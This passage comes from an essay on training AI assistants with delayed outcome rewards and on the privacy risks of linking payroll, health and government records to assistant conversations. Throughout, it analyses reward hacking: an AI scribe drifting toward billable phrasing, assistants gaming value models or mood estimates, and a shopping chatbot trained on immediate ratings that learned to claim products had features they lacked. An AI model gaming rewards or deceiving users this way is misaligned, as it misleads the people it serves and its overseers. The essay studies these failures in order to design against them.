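If a vendor trained its scribe partly on how much insurers paid for each visit, notes that mentioned a billable condition would earn more reward, so training would make such mentions more likely. Without inventing anything, the scribe could turn a patient's remark about feeling tired after the birth into a clinical phrase that a coder would associate with anemia, and leave the doctor to approve it. None of the coding studies shows a trained system doing this, but it could happen without any intent to raise payments, just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye without intending to.

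A vendor could get a similar result without training on revenue. If hospitals renew contracts for whichever AI scribe brings in the most money, the scribes that remain in use will be the ones that write the most profitable notes.

The main safeguard is the doctor who reviews each note, often in a hurry and with no financial reason to object to a higher billing code. GAO warns that few independent studies have examined these tools' accuracy, and that some tools may not store the recordings. Without a recording, nobody can later check the note against what the patient said.

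The job-search assistant could be in the same position if its operator gave it more to do. An assistant that registers users as self-employed, files their earnings reports or tells a benefits office why they stopped looking for work can raise its reward by filling in forms. So could one that enters patients' readings for a provider in Medicare's ACCESS scheme. Before training, the operator should list every field that affects the reward and every person or program that can change it. The reward should exclude any field the assistant can write to, unless someone with no stake in the result fills it in.

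The operator will also have to keep revising the rules. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, a chapter in a book on the job-training standards, points out that staff learn a measure's weaknesses through daily experience, so designers should expect to review their rules regularly. The Department of Labor took eight years to replace the measure based on the day a case closed. An assistant that the operator retrains every few weeks could exploit a similar weakness long before such a slow review fixed it.

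## Training on outcomes that arrive months or years later

Waiting improves both self-reports and administrative records. A user can judge interview advice better after the interview, and a payroll file can't show that a job lasted until enough time has passed. But a developer who retrains an assistant every few weeks needs a reward long before then.

### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

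*Position*, which calls for an opt-in well-being mode, suggests building it in stages. Developers would ask volunteers how things were going days or weeks after a conversation, use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after checking that they measure something real. The questions could come from established scales such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Replies that each seem fine can do harm over weeks. For example, if a user keeps asking whether a silent romantic interest is just busy, repeated comforting replies can delay an honest look at the situation.

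Google researchers make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, citing a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also explain why such evidence rarely reaches the people who train models. Diaries and panel studies are hard to scale, changes in users are hard to trace to the model's behavior because so much else happens in their lives, and the results usually arrive after the model is finished.

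In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) want to convert long-term measures into rewards or constraints for training. One way to get enough data is to have a model estimate people's scores on a psychological scale from their writing, instead of giving them the questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be poor, partly because someone who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. Training on the estimates would make them less accurate, because an assistant could raise a user's estimated mood by changing the subject whenever the user said something sad.

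None of these papers proposes linking conversations to payroll, medical or school records. The closest is BITE, a browser extension that *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested on eight people for two weeks. BITE prompts the user to rate a chatbot's answer, then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it prompts the user for a second rating.

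The extension collected both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 of those 71, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. The study had eight participants, and 69 percent of the conversations were about homework, so it demonstrates the method more than it establishes anything about chatbots.

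In BITE, Gebreegziabher and colleagues use the email only to decide when to ask, not as proof that anything happened. A job-search assistant could use the same trigger to ask about its interview coaching once an invitation arrived. But this trigger would miss people who heard nothing from employers, so the operator would also need to question some users on a fixed date.

### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

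Suppose half of the assistant's users find work, and the operator wants to know whether a new version raises that share by one percentage point. A yes-or-no outcome with a 50 percent chance has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000 users

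The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a five-point improvement would take only about 1,600 users per version. But a one-point improvement is still worth having, because among 100,000 users it means 1,000 more people in work.

That calculation is for a single comparison between two finished versions. Training requires working out which of the assistant's many habits to change, and the reward is sparse. Someone might exchange 300 messages with the assistant and produce only one yes-or-no outcome. Deciding which messages deserve the credit is the *credit assignment* problem. If advising people to phone employers raises their chance of getting a job by one percentage point, detecting that effect alone takes another 39,000 users who got the advice and 39,000 who didn't. An algorithm can estimate the effects of many habits from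 the same data, but each user still provides only one outcome.

Training will also credit some habits with outcomes they didn't cause. Users who ask for a mock interview may be more determined than other users, so they would find more jobs even if the mock interviews were useless. This is confounding, and adding data from more users won't remove it. The operator could randomly vary whether the assistant offers a mock interview, but would have to do the same for every other habit it wanted to evaluate.

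A model may no longer be in use by the time its outcomes arrive. With a wait as long as Restart's 21 months, the operator of an assistant launched in January 2027 would get the results in October 2028. Results from a retired model could still help the operator learn which advice works, but they wouldn't show how the current model behaves.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Doctors use tumor size this way in cancer trials, because it can take years to learn how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome.

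The operator would first fit a model to older records of people whose early and late outcomes are both known, to predict the late outcome from the early ones and people's backgrounds. That prediction is the surrogate index. The operator would then run a new randomized test, wait only for the early outcomes, and compare the average index in the two groups.

For example, suppose that in the older records, having a job in the first quarter adds 0.2 to the predicted chance of working five years later, and having one in the second quarter adds 0.5. If a new version of the assistant raises employment by 4 points in the first quarter and 2 points in the second, its predicted effect after five years is

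0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8 percentage points

This equals the true long-term effect only under three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Who gets which version is as good as random, given people's backgrounds | Keen users choose the new version themselves |
| Surrogacy | Once the early outcomes and backgrounds are known, the version a person used says nothing more about the late outcome | One version leads to jobs that look the same at six months but end sooner |
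| Comparability | Early outcomes predict late ones equally well in the old records and the new test | The old records come from a stronger job market |

A World Bank blog post illustrates the third problem with a job training trial in Guatemala. The evaluators use Mexican social security records to estimate how early employment relates to later employment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They had nine years of employment and earnings data from unemployment insurance records. They pretended not to know the long-term outcomes in Riverside, where the program urged people to take any job they could find. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places that emphasized training more, without using data on who had been in the program there.

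In Riverside, the program raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters gave a similar estimate, with a standard error 35 percent smaller. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out later changes in employment that the early outcomes can't predict.

The result is encouraging, and it came from the kind of records the job-search operator might use. The test was a little easier than it sounds, though, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that went into the index. Riverside is also only one program. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of such tests to learn which early outcomes are enough for which kinds of program. Job Corps would be a good candidate because its earnings gains faded after the survey ended.

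An operator with separate old and new datasets can't test surrogacy, because the data doesn't show both the version and the late outcome for any one person. But Athey and colleagues calculate how wrong the index could be. In an evenly split test where the early outcomes barely differ between the groups, the error can be nearly as large as the effect that bypasses those outcomes. If the operator thinks this effect could be up to 3 points in either direction, the estimate of 1.8 points becomes a range from about −1.2 to 4.8, so the new version might be making things worse.

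### When the early outcome misleads

Detroit's welfare-to-work program shows how this can happen with jobs. The city assigned clients in rotation, which was almost as good as random, to contractors that offered similar services but placed different numbers of people with temporary-help agencies. In *Do Temporary Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low Skilled Workers*, Autor and Houseman found that temporary placements did not improve people's later earnings and employment and may have reduced them, while jobs directly with an employer raised earnings substantially over seven quarters. But an earlier version of the study reports that temporary placements led to significant earnings gains in the short term.

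An index built from early earnings alone would therefore have favored contractors that relied on temp agencies. An assistant trained on that index would probably learn to recommend agency work, which is also the quickest to find. Adding the type of employer to the index might fix this error, if the old records included it.

An average also doesn't show who gained and who lost. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that leads loyal subscribers to use a service much more but slightly discourages those who were about to cancel. Total use rises in the short term, but more people leave in the long term. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can occur even when the change affects cancellation only through early use, because something else, such as loyalty, influences both. *The Proximal Surrogate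 Index* (2026) develops an estimator for cases where such a factor is missing from the data.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities how often short-run and long-run effects point in opposite directions. Most thought that such reversals were rare, and that published examples make them look more common because reversals are interesting. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. It also argues that faster testing can be worth some wrong decisions, since a company can then try more ideas.

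Two months is still a short time in a person's career, and the size of an effect can change a lot even if its direction doesn't. Pinterest's badges raised daily use by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent later. In a test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The experts also named exceptions where effects reverse direction more often, including changes to the quality of content. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. An assistant that gives better but less pleasant advice is more like that exception than like a typical website test.

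The 95 percent figure also comes from changes that nobody had optimized for the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of how such optimization can go wrong. Suppose that, in past experiments, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity would then no longer predict day-60 activity.

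*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) offers some evidence that an operator can optimize a surrogate index safely. The study used one to decide which newspaper subscribers should get a special offer, then tracked the actual revenue from them over 18 months. Rules learned from the index did about as well as rules learned from actual revenue over the full period, while rules learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison with actual revenue had little statistical power. Choosing who gets an offer is also much weaker optimization than training a model to write every sentence.

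The experts preferred to learn the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments rather than ordinary records, because active users tend to stay active for reasons unrelated to the product. But if one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic people, its early and late results will both be high, so the two will seem linked even across experiments that changed nothing. A team can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in half, then taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other. This approach also needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and few companies have enough.

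The practical answer for the job-search operator is to keep a holdout group on an old version for a year or more. Sigerson and colleagues found "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The comparison with newer versions will come too late to guide the next update, but it will show whether the index has been predicting real jobs.

### Rewarding progress along the way

A surrogate index gives one prediction per person, which is enough to choose between versions of an assistant but does little to show which reply helped. *Position* suggests using a value model for this. A developer would train the model on finished cases to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, then reward the assistant whenever the predicted outcome improved.

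Paying for predicted progress can go wrong if the assistant can earn the same reward repeatedly, for example by discouraging a user and then cheering them up. Andrew Ng and two colleagues worked out in 1999 how to prevent this, with a method called *potential-based reward shaping*. Let Φ be the predicted chance of success at any moment. Each step then earns a bonus of

γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. With γ set to 1, the bonus is simply the change in the prediction, so a drop costs exactly as much as a rise earns. At the end, Φ goes to zero and the real outcome arrives, worth 100 for a job and 0 for no job.

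| Moment | Predicted chance of a job (Φ) | Reward if the user gets a job | Reward if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | – | – |
| Assistant improves the CV | 45 | +15 | +15 |
| Mock interview goes well | 60 | +15 | +15 |
| Assistant gives poor advice about salary | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Outcome arrives | 0 | 100 − 50 = +50 | 0 − 50 = −50 |
| Total | | +70 | −30 |

The total is the real outcome minus the starting prediction of 30, whatever happened in between. The assistant can't change the starting prediction, so the behavior that earns the highest total is still the one that gets the most people into work. The bonuses only deliver some of the reward sooner, which makes it easier to learn from.

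This guarantee depends on the last row. If the operator trains on the bonuses and never waits for the outcome, the total is the final prediction minus the first one, here +20. The assistant then earns the most reward by raising the value model's final prediction. For example, it could ask about a user's qualifications and avoid the gaps in their CV, which would raise the prediction without improving the user's chances. Meta's chatbot learned a similar shortcut with its goodbyes.

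Shaping therefore helps with credit assignment but doesn't remove the wait for real outcomes. An operator could use the predictions for quick updates and correct them as real outcomes come in, but between corrections it would be rewarding a surrogate. *Position* also stresses that someone still has to choose the outcome. For example, even a perfect value model for "any job within three months" would steer the assistant toward temp agencies.

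The alternatives in *Position* differ mainly in the resources they require. Scoring each reply for signs that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view, takes the fewest, but researchers must still check that those signs lead to better lives. Comparing whole conversations by how they turned out takes the most, because it requires a real outcome for every conversation, but it avoids having to guess which reply mattered.

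### Simulating the consequences

Another approach is to simulate how a chatbot's advice might turn out and show the result to the rater. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If the rater sees a likely outcome first, the chatbot is rewarded less for making empty promises.

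The main test of the idea used a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three options only by asking the chatbot. The customer then chose one or bought nothing. In ordinary training, the customer gave a rating right after choosing. In hindsight training, a larger language model told the customer whether the product had the feature before the customer gave the rating.

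The researchers scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1.

| Llama-2-7B after training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
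| Hindsight, simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. Its customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training made the chatbot more honest, but the average benefit, 0.18, was still far below the best possible score.

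Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot based on a different model, Llama-3-8B, with either ordinary or hindsight training. Immediately afterward, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary training and 3.69 for hindsight training. After they learned what they had bought, the rating for ordinary training fell to 2.65, while the rating for hindsight training was 3.71. Among buyers, 64 percent of those who used the chatbot with ordinary training wanted to return the product, compared with 23 percent for hindsight training. The true benefit was −0.16 with ordinary training and 0.43 with hindsight training. An operator who compared only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot.

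The shoppers spent no real money and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. The larger limitation is that these consequences were easy to simulate, because a table listed whether each television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for which cover letters lead to interviews, so a simulator would have to guess. If it wrongly predicted that employers would like bold cover letters, training would teach the assistant to encourage them.

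Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the chatbot can't persuade it to make a more favorable prediction. The result with the small model supports this. But the chatbot can still exploit the simulator by steering users toward choices it overrates, and harder training makes the chatbot more likely to find them. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated people become less realistic over longer periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from the simulator's training data. Hindsight simulation is therefore most useful against false claims about facts that somebody can check. Before using it for careers or health, an operator would need to compare the simulator's predictions with what happened to real people.

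### Learning from recorded deaths

Medicine has a more direct precedent. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on a recorded outcome that nobody can fake by flattering a patient. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the right doses.

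The researchers took about 17,000 intensive-care admissions from a US database and divided each into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and doses into 25 combinations. The system received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The researchers used reinforcement learning to estimate which doses tended to lead to survival. In a second database, the death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the system's recommendations.

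That doesn't prove the recommendations would save lives. Doctors choose doses partly by how ill someone looks, and the records may not capture everything they noticed. If the system's doses resemble what doctors give to patients who are already recovering, those patients will do well whether or not the doses helped. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues raised this problem in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), along with a less obvious one about sample size. To judge a new treatment plan from old records, researchers rely on patients whose doctors followed that plan by chance. If doctors agreed with the plan half of the time at each of ten steps, the share who followed it throughout would be

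0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 percent

so 17,000 admissions would contain about 17 complete examples. The researchers had also picked the final system from 500 candidates by its estimated performance. They used a cautious estimate, which reduces the optimizer's curse but can't correct for confounding.

Later work has made such systems safer and narrower. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four kinds of dangerous decision and changed the reward to discourage them. The retrained system made fewer of them without losing estimated performance. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) considered only when doctors should add vasopressin. The learned rule would have started the drug in 87 percent of patients, while only 31 percent actually received it. Patients whose treatment matched the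 rule had about 19 percent lower odds of dying in hospital. A rule for one drug is much easier to test in a randomized trial than a complete treatment plan, but the 19 percent figure still comes from comparing patients whose doctors made different choices.

### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

GeoMatch, a system for deciding where newly arrived refugees should live, is closer to the job-search assistant. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) described the method in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. A model trained on past arrivals predicts how likely someone of a given age, education and origin is to find work in each location. The software then assigns families to locations in a way that maximizes total predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity.

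The researchers applied the method to past arrivals. Under its recommendations, predicted employment 90 days after arrival rose from about 34 to 48 percent in the United States, and predicted employment in the third year rose from about 15 to 26 percent in Switzerland.

Confounding is less of a concern here than in intensive care, because Switzerland had assigned asylum seekers to its cantons largely at random. The software also has no contact with the people it places, so it can't influence how they report their outcomes. It makes only one decision per family, from a short list of places, so there is no need to work out which of several decisions led to an outcome.

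The predicted gains are probably too high, though. The software picks the locations with the highest predictions, which tend to be overestimates (the optimizer's curse). It could also make jobs harder to find by sending many people with the same skills to a town with few suitable openings. The Swiss migration authority therefore arranged a pilot in which the algorithm places some asylum seekers and the usual procedure places others, to compare how many in each group actually find work.

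The measurement date matters here too. US resettlement agencies check employment at 90 days because the government asks them to report it, so that is the outcome available for training. Detroit's temp workers would also have counted as successes at 90 days. The Swiss version uses employment in the third year, and that delay is workable because the link between a person's background and a local job market changes more slowly than a chatbot does.

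## Linking records to AI use: privacy, consent and surveillance

The refugee-placement software learned from government records alone, since none of the refugees had talked to it. The operator of the job-search assistant would need a more sensitive file that joins each user's earnings to their conversations. That file doesn't exist yet, and once somebody builds it, other people may want it for other purposes. Users who expect this may refuse to have their records linked or avoid the assistant, which can distort the measurements.

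### How records get matched

The easiest way to link two files is through a number that appears in both, such as a Social Security number. Without one, analysts compare names, birth dates and addresses, and estimate how likely it is that two entries belong to the same person. The standard method comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969). For each field, analysts divide the chance that it matches if the entries belong to the same person by the chance that it matches if they belong to different people.

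Suppose the operator is looking for one user in a payroll file of a million people (the numbers are invented). The surname agrees in 95 percent of true pairs and, because it is fairly rare, in only 0.1 percent of false ones, a ratio of 950. The birth date agrees in 97 percent of true pairs and one in 20,000 false ones, a ratio of 19,400. Any given entry starts with odds of about one in a million of being the right one, so if both fields agree the odds become

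950 × 19,400 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 18 to 1

which is a 95 percent chance of a true match. If 1 percent of people share the surname, the chance is only about 65 percent. Analysts must also choose how sure to be before accepting a match. A low threshold lets in more false matches, and a high one misses more true ones.

A missed match usually enters the data as zero earnings, and a false match gives the user a stranger's earnings. If 10 percent of users are unmatched and 5 percent are matched to a stranger with every version of the assistant, a true gain of $100 would be measured as $85. Errors that differ between versions are worse, because a version that happened to prompt users for their full legal names would get more matches and so appear to raise earnings.

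Even a correct match can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2025 the US government connected SAVE, its system for checking people's immigration status, to Social Security records so that states could check their voter lists. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the department sends names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration. Staff there return a true-or-false result for each of the three fields, along with indicators of citizenship, death and foreign birth. If the department sent only part of a number, it also gets back the full number for its own records.

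Texas ran its voter list through SAVE and announced that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. County officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21 percent, were citizens, according to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), an article from a voting-rights news site. SAVE disproportionately flags naturalized citizens by mistake, likely in part because it finds the right person but uses an old record from before they became a citizen.

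### What the link would reveal

Matching payroll records to conversations with an AI assistant attaches a legal name and a tax record to everything a user typed, even if they signed up under a nickname. The conversations contain much more personal information than the payroll entry, which has little more than a name, an employer and an amount. Someone preparing for an interview might have told the assistant about a criminal conviction, the depression behind a gap in their CV, or cash work that they never declared.

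Health and police files would let an operator reward recovery or fewer arrests, but users would lose more privacy. A user of a rehabilitation app might describe a relapse that no doctor or police officer knows about. Once somebody links the conversation to a police file, it becomes evidence against the user.

### Statistical use and decisions about a person

Privacy law often distinguishes between using records to learn about groups and using them to decide something about one person. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must state why it is collecting personal data and may not later use the data in ways that are incompatible with that purpose. Research and statistics count as compatible if the organization has suitable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, a statistical result is aggregate data, and nobody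 may use it for "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

US rules depend more on who holds the data. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers data that people give to federal agencies on the promise that it will be used only for statistical purposes. Those purposes include describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members, but not law enforcement or anything else that affects a particular person's rights or benefits. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a person's written consent before a federal agency discloses their records, with exceptions that include a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. A separate, stricter law covers tax records. No comprehensive federal privacy law covers AI conversations stored by a company.

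Training an AI system doesn't fit neatly into either category, and it helps to separate the ways an operator might use the link:

- *Comparing versions.* The operator learns that users of version A earned more on average than users of version B. This is ordinary statistics, and nobody has to read a conversation alongside a wage record.
- *Rewarding conversations.* Each user's earnings become the reward for that user's conversations. Nobody makes a decision about the user, but the process handles individual records, and the result is a model rather than a table of averages.
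- *Personalizing advice.* The assistant looks up a user's work history and decides which jobs to suggest. This is a decision about a person, and a bad one could cost them a career.

It is hard to say whether using records to reward conversations is a purely statistical use. Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and in a 2024 opinion the EU's data protection authorities declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The use can also change after training. A model that learned from linked records that people with certain histories rarely keep office jobs could start steering such users toward warehouse jobs, even though the operator had called the training statistical. I would judge the use by whether the model can reveal someone's details and whether anyone uses it to sort people, rather than by the operator's label.

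### Denmark's life2vec

Danish researchers have already trained a large model, life2vec, on linked records, though not on conversations. The records cover a population of six million, and the government's statistics office, Statistics Denmark, holds them under tight access rules, according to Northeastern University's *A new AI model can predict human lifespan, researchers say*. The researchers turned each person's records into a timeline of events, such as a pay rise or a hospital stay. They treated the events like words in a sentence and used the same type of architecture as a language model.

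Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports that life2vec was more than 78 percent accurate at predicting whether people would die within four years, and about 73 percent accurate at predicting whether they would leave Denmark. The model could also predict some answers to a personality questionnaire, so records can reveal things that people have disclosed only in a survey.

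The predictions from life2vec are far too weak for decisions about individuals. If 20 of every 1,000 people aged 35 to 65 die within four years, and the model is right about 78 percent of both those who die and those who survive, it would flag about 16 people who die and 216 who survive. Only about 7 percent of those flagged would die. The researchers prohibited using the model for automated decisions about individuals or for profiling. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a co-author, said that nobody should use it for prediction on real people.

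These protections come from Danish institutions, and the model would work equally well without them. Sune Lehmann, who led the work, said he was comfortable with it partly because he trusts the Danish government, and that he would not be comfortable building such a model in the United States. An operator also can't fully copy the arrangement. Researchers can study life2vec entirely inside a controlled environment, but a job-search assistant has to be deployed outside it to be useful, along with whatever the assistant has memorized.

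### How purposes shifted in the United States

In 2025 US agencies began using several large sets of records for new purposes, and the resulting lawsuits have gone different ways.

Tax records are the clearest example. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), after the IRS agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), ICE requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and the IRS gave it 47,289. The IRS had matched 90 percent of those by name and taxpayer number. The law also requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, but for these matches the IRS only checked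 that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, and some of the fields said "Unknown Address".

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because the tax code allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations. But on September 8 the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that it processed millions of records "without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The court also noted that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy" (FedScoop, 2026, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). A judge in Massachusetts had separately barred immigration authorities from using the addresses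 they already had, and the government appealed.

The Social Security dispute was about who may see the records. In early 2025 the agency gave identifiable records to staff of DOGE, a new unit meant to make government technology more efficient. A district judge blocked the access, but the Supreme Court suspended the block. In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out the block in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), because the courts might be able to repair the harm later with damages or an order to delete the data. Nine of the fifteen judges nevertheless agreed that showing someone's private records to unauthorized staff is a real injury, even if nobody misuses them. They compared it to a psychiatrist handing a patient's journal to the office janitor.

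By then the government had admitted that DOGE had used an unauthorized outside server to share Social Security data. It also said that team members may have agreed to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The district judge opened an investigation into whether DOGE had defied her orders. The government asked her to stop, arguing that the Social Security Administration no longer had a DOGE team (Social Security Administration, *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order*, 2026). She refused (Law360, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). In October another judge ruled that the government's personnel office had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to millions of people's information (Rogelberg, *Judge*, 2026).

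States can keep using the SAVE system, including its link to Social Security records, while a court case over the link continues. A district judge ruled against the link in June 2026, and the appeals court refused to suspend that decision. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on September 25 by a vote of 6 to 3 (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, 2026).

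People had supplied this information to pay taxes, receive benefits or hold a job. An operator who tells users that their linked data will be used only to improve the assistant may be sincere, but can't guarantee what a future owner, court or government will do with it. Deleting the link as soon as the calculation is finished protects users better than a promise about its purpose.

### Refusal and avoidance

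If the operator asks users for permission to link their records, some will refuse. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies, in which about two-thirds of patients agreed to let researchers use their records. Those who agreed differed from those who didn't, but not in a consistent direction, so there is no standard way to correct for the bias.

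Refusals to link records don't always bias results much. In *Assessing the Magnitude of Non-Consent Biases in Linked Survey and Administrative Data* (2012), Sakshaug and Kreuter used German employment records that covered both people who had agreed to linkage and people who had refused. Refusals biased only a few estimates, and generally by less than survey nonresponse or misreporting did. But those people were answering a research institute's survey, and AI users may be much less willing to let a company link their tax records to their private conversations.

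If an operator asks for consent before randomly assigning people to a version of the assistant, the version can't affect who agrees. The comparison among those who agreed is then fair, though the results may not apply to users who refused.

Avoidance is harder to fix because it changes the record itself. From 2008 to 2014, a US program called Secure Communities checked the immigration status of everyone local police arrested. *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) found that, as the program spread, fewer Hispanic citizens enrolled in food assistance and subsidized health insurance, especially in households that included noncitizens. The citizens themselves couldn't be deported, but they apparently feared exposing someone else. An evaluator using benefit records would have mistaken the effect of this fear for a drop in need.

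*Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) found a similar pattern among Americans who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned. They were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, which all keep records, but no less likely to take part in volunteer or religious groups, which mostly don't. The study was not an experiment, but general withdrawal from society would not by itself explain this difference, because it would have reduced both kinds of contact.

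The tax dispute has raised the same concern, though as a party's claim in a lawsuit rather than a measurement. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that a lawyer for a nonprofit that gives tax advice told the appeals court that the nonprofit could not provide its core services because of the IRS policy's effect on its clients.

Suppose 50 of the job-search assistant's 100 users find work, but 10 of them take cash jobs instead of payroll ones because they fear having their payroll records linked to their use of the assistant. The payroll file would show 40 successes. If one version of the assistant explained the link clearly and another barely mentioned it, the clear version would lead more users to avoid payroll jobs and so earn a lower reward. Training would then teach the assistant to say less about the surveillance.

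### When voluntary sharing stops being optional

Consent also means less if refusing makes a person look bad. Economists call it *unraveling* when this pressure leads more and more people to disclose, and they trace the idea to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

An AI assistant could use linked records to give five job applicants reliability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If an employer assumes that anyone who withholds a score is average, at 60, the applicants with 80 and 100 benefit from showing theirs. The average among the other three is then 40, so the applicant with 60 also benefits from disclosing. That lowers the average of the undisclosed scores to 30, and the applicant with 40 discloses too. Only the applicant with 20 still has a reason to stay silent, and the employer can infer from the silence that the score is low.

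*Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that AI assistants will spread voluntary disclosure of personal data to much of life, because they could make it easy and believable. It warns that privacy law can't prevent people from choosing to disclose. More than 21 million US drivers already share driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40 percent.

A law can limit the pressure to disclose by restricting the person who receives the information. US employers, for example, generally may not ask for genetic test results. People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that people who received no information didn't infer the worst, so those with poor results could keep quiet. An operator can avoid creating this pressure by never giving users a score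 or certificate that they could show to an employer.

Knutson reports that the Department of Homeland Security has tried to make disaster and anti-terrorism funding conditional on using SAVE, which the government defends as a voluntary tool for states. A benefits office could put similarly direct pressure on job seekers by requiring them to use a linked assistant to keep their payments.

### Surveys can be intrusive too

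Self-reports also raise privacy problems, even though people can decide what to say. A daily question about mood produces 365 entries a year about someone's state of mind, compared with the four about their wages that a US payroll file adds. Once the operator stores the answers, a court or a hacker can obtain them like any other records.

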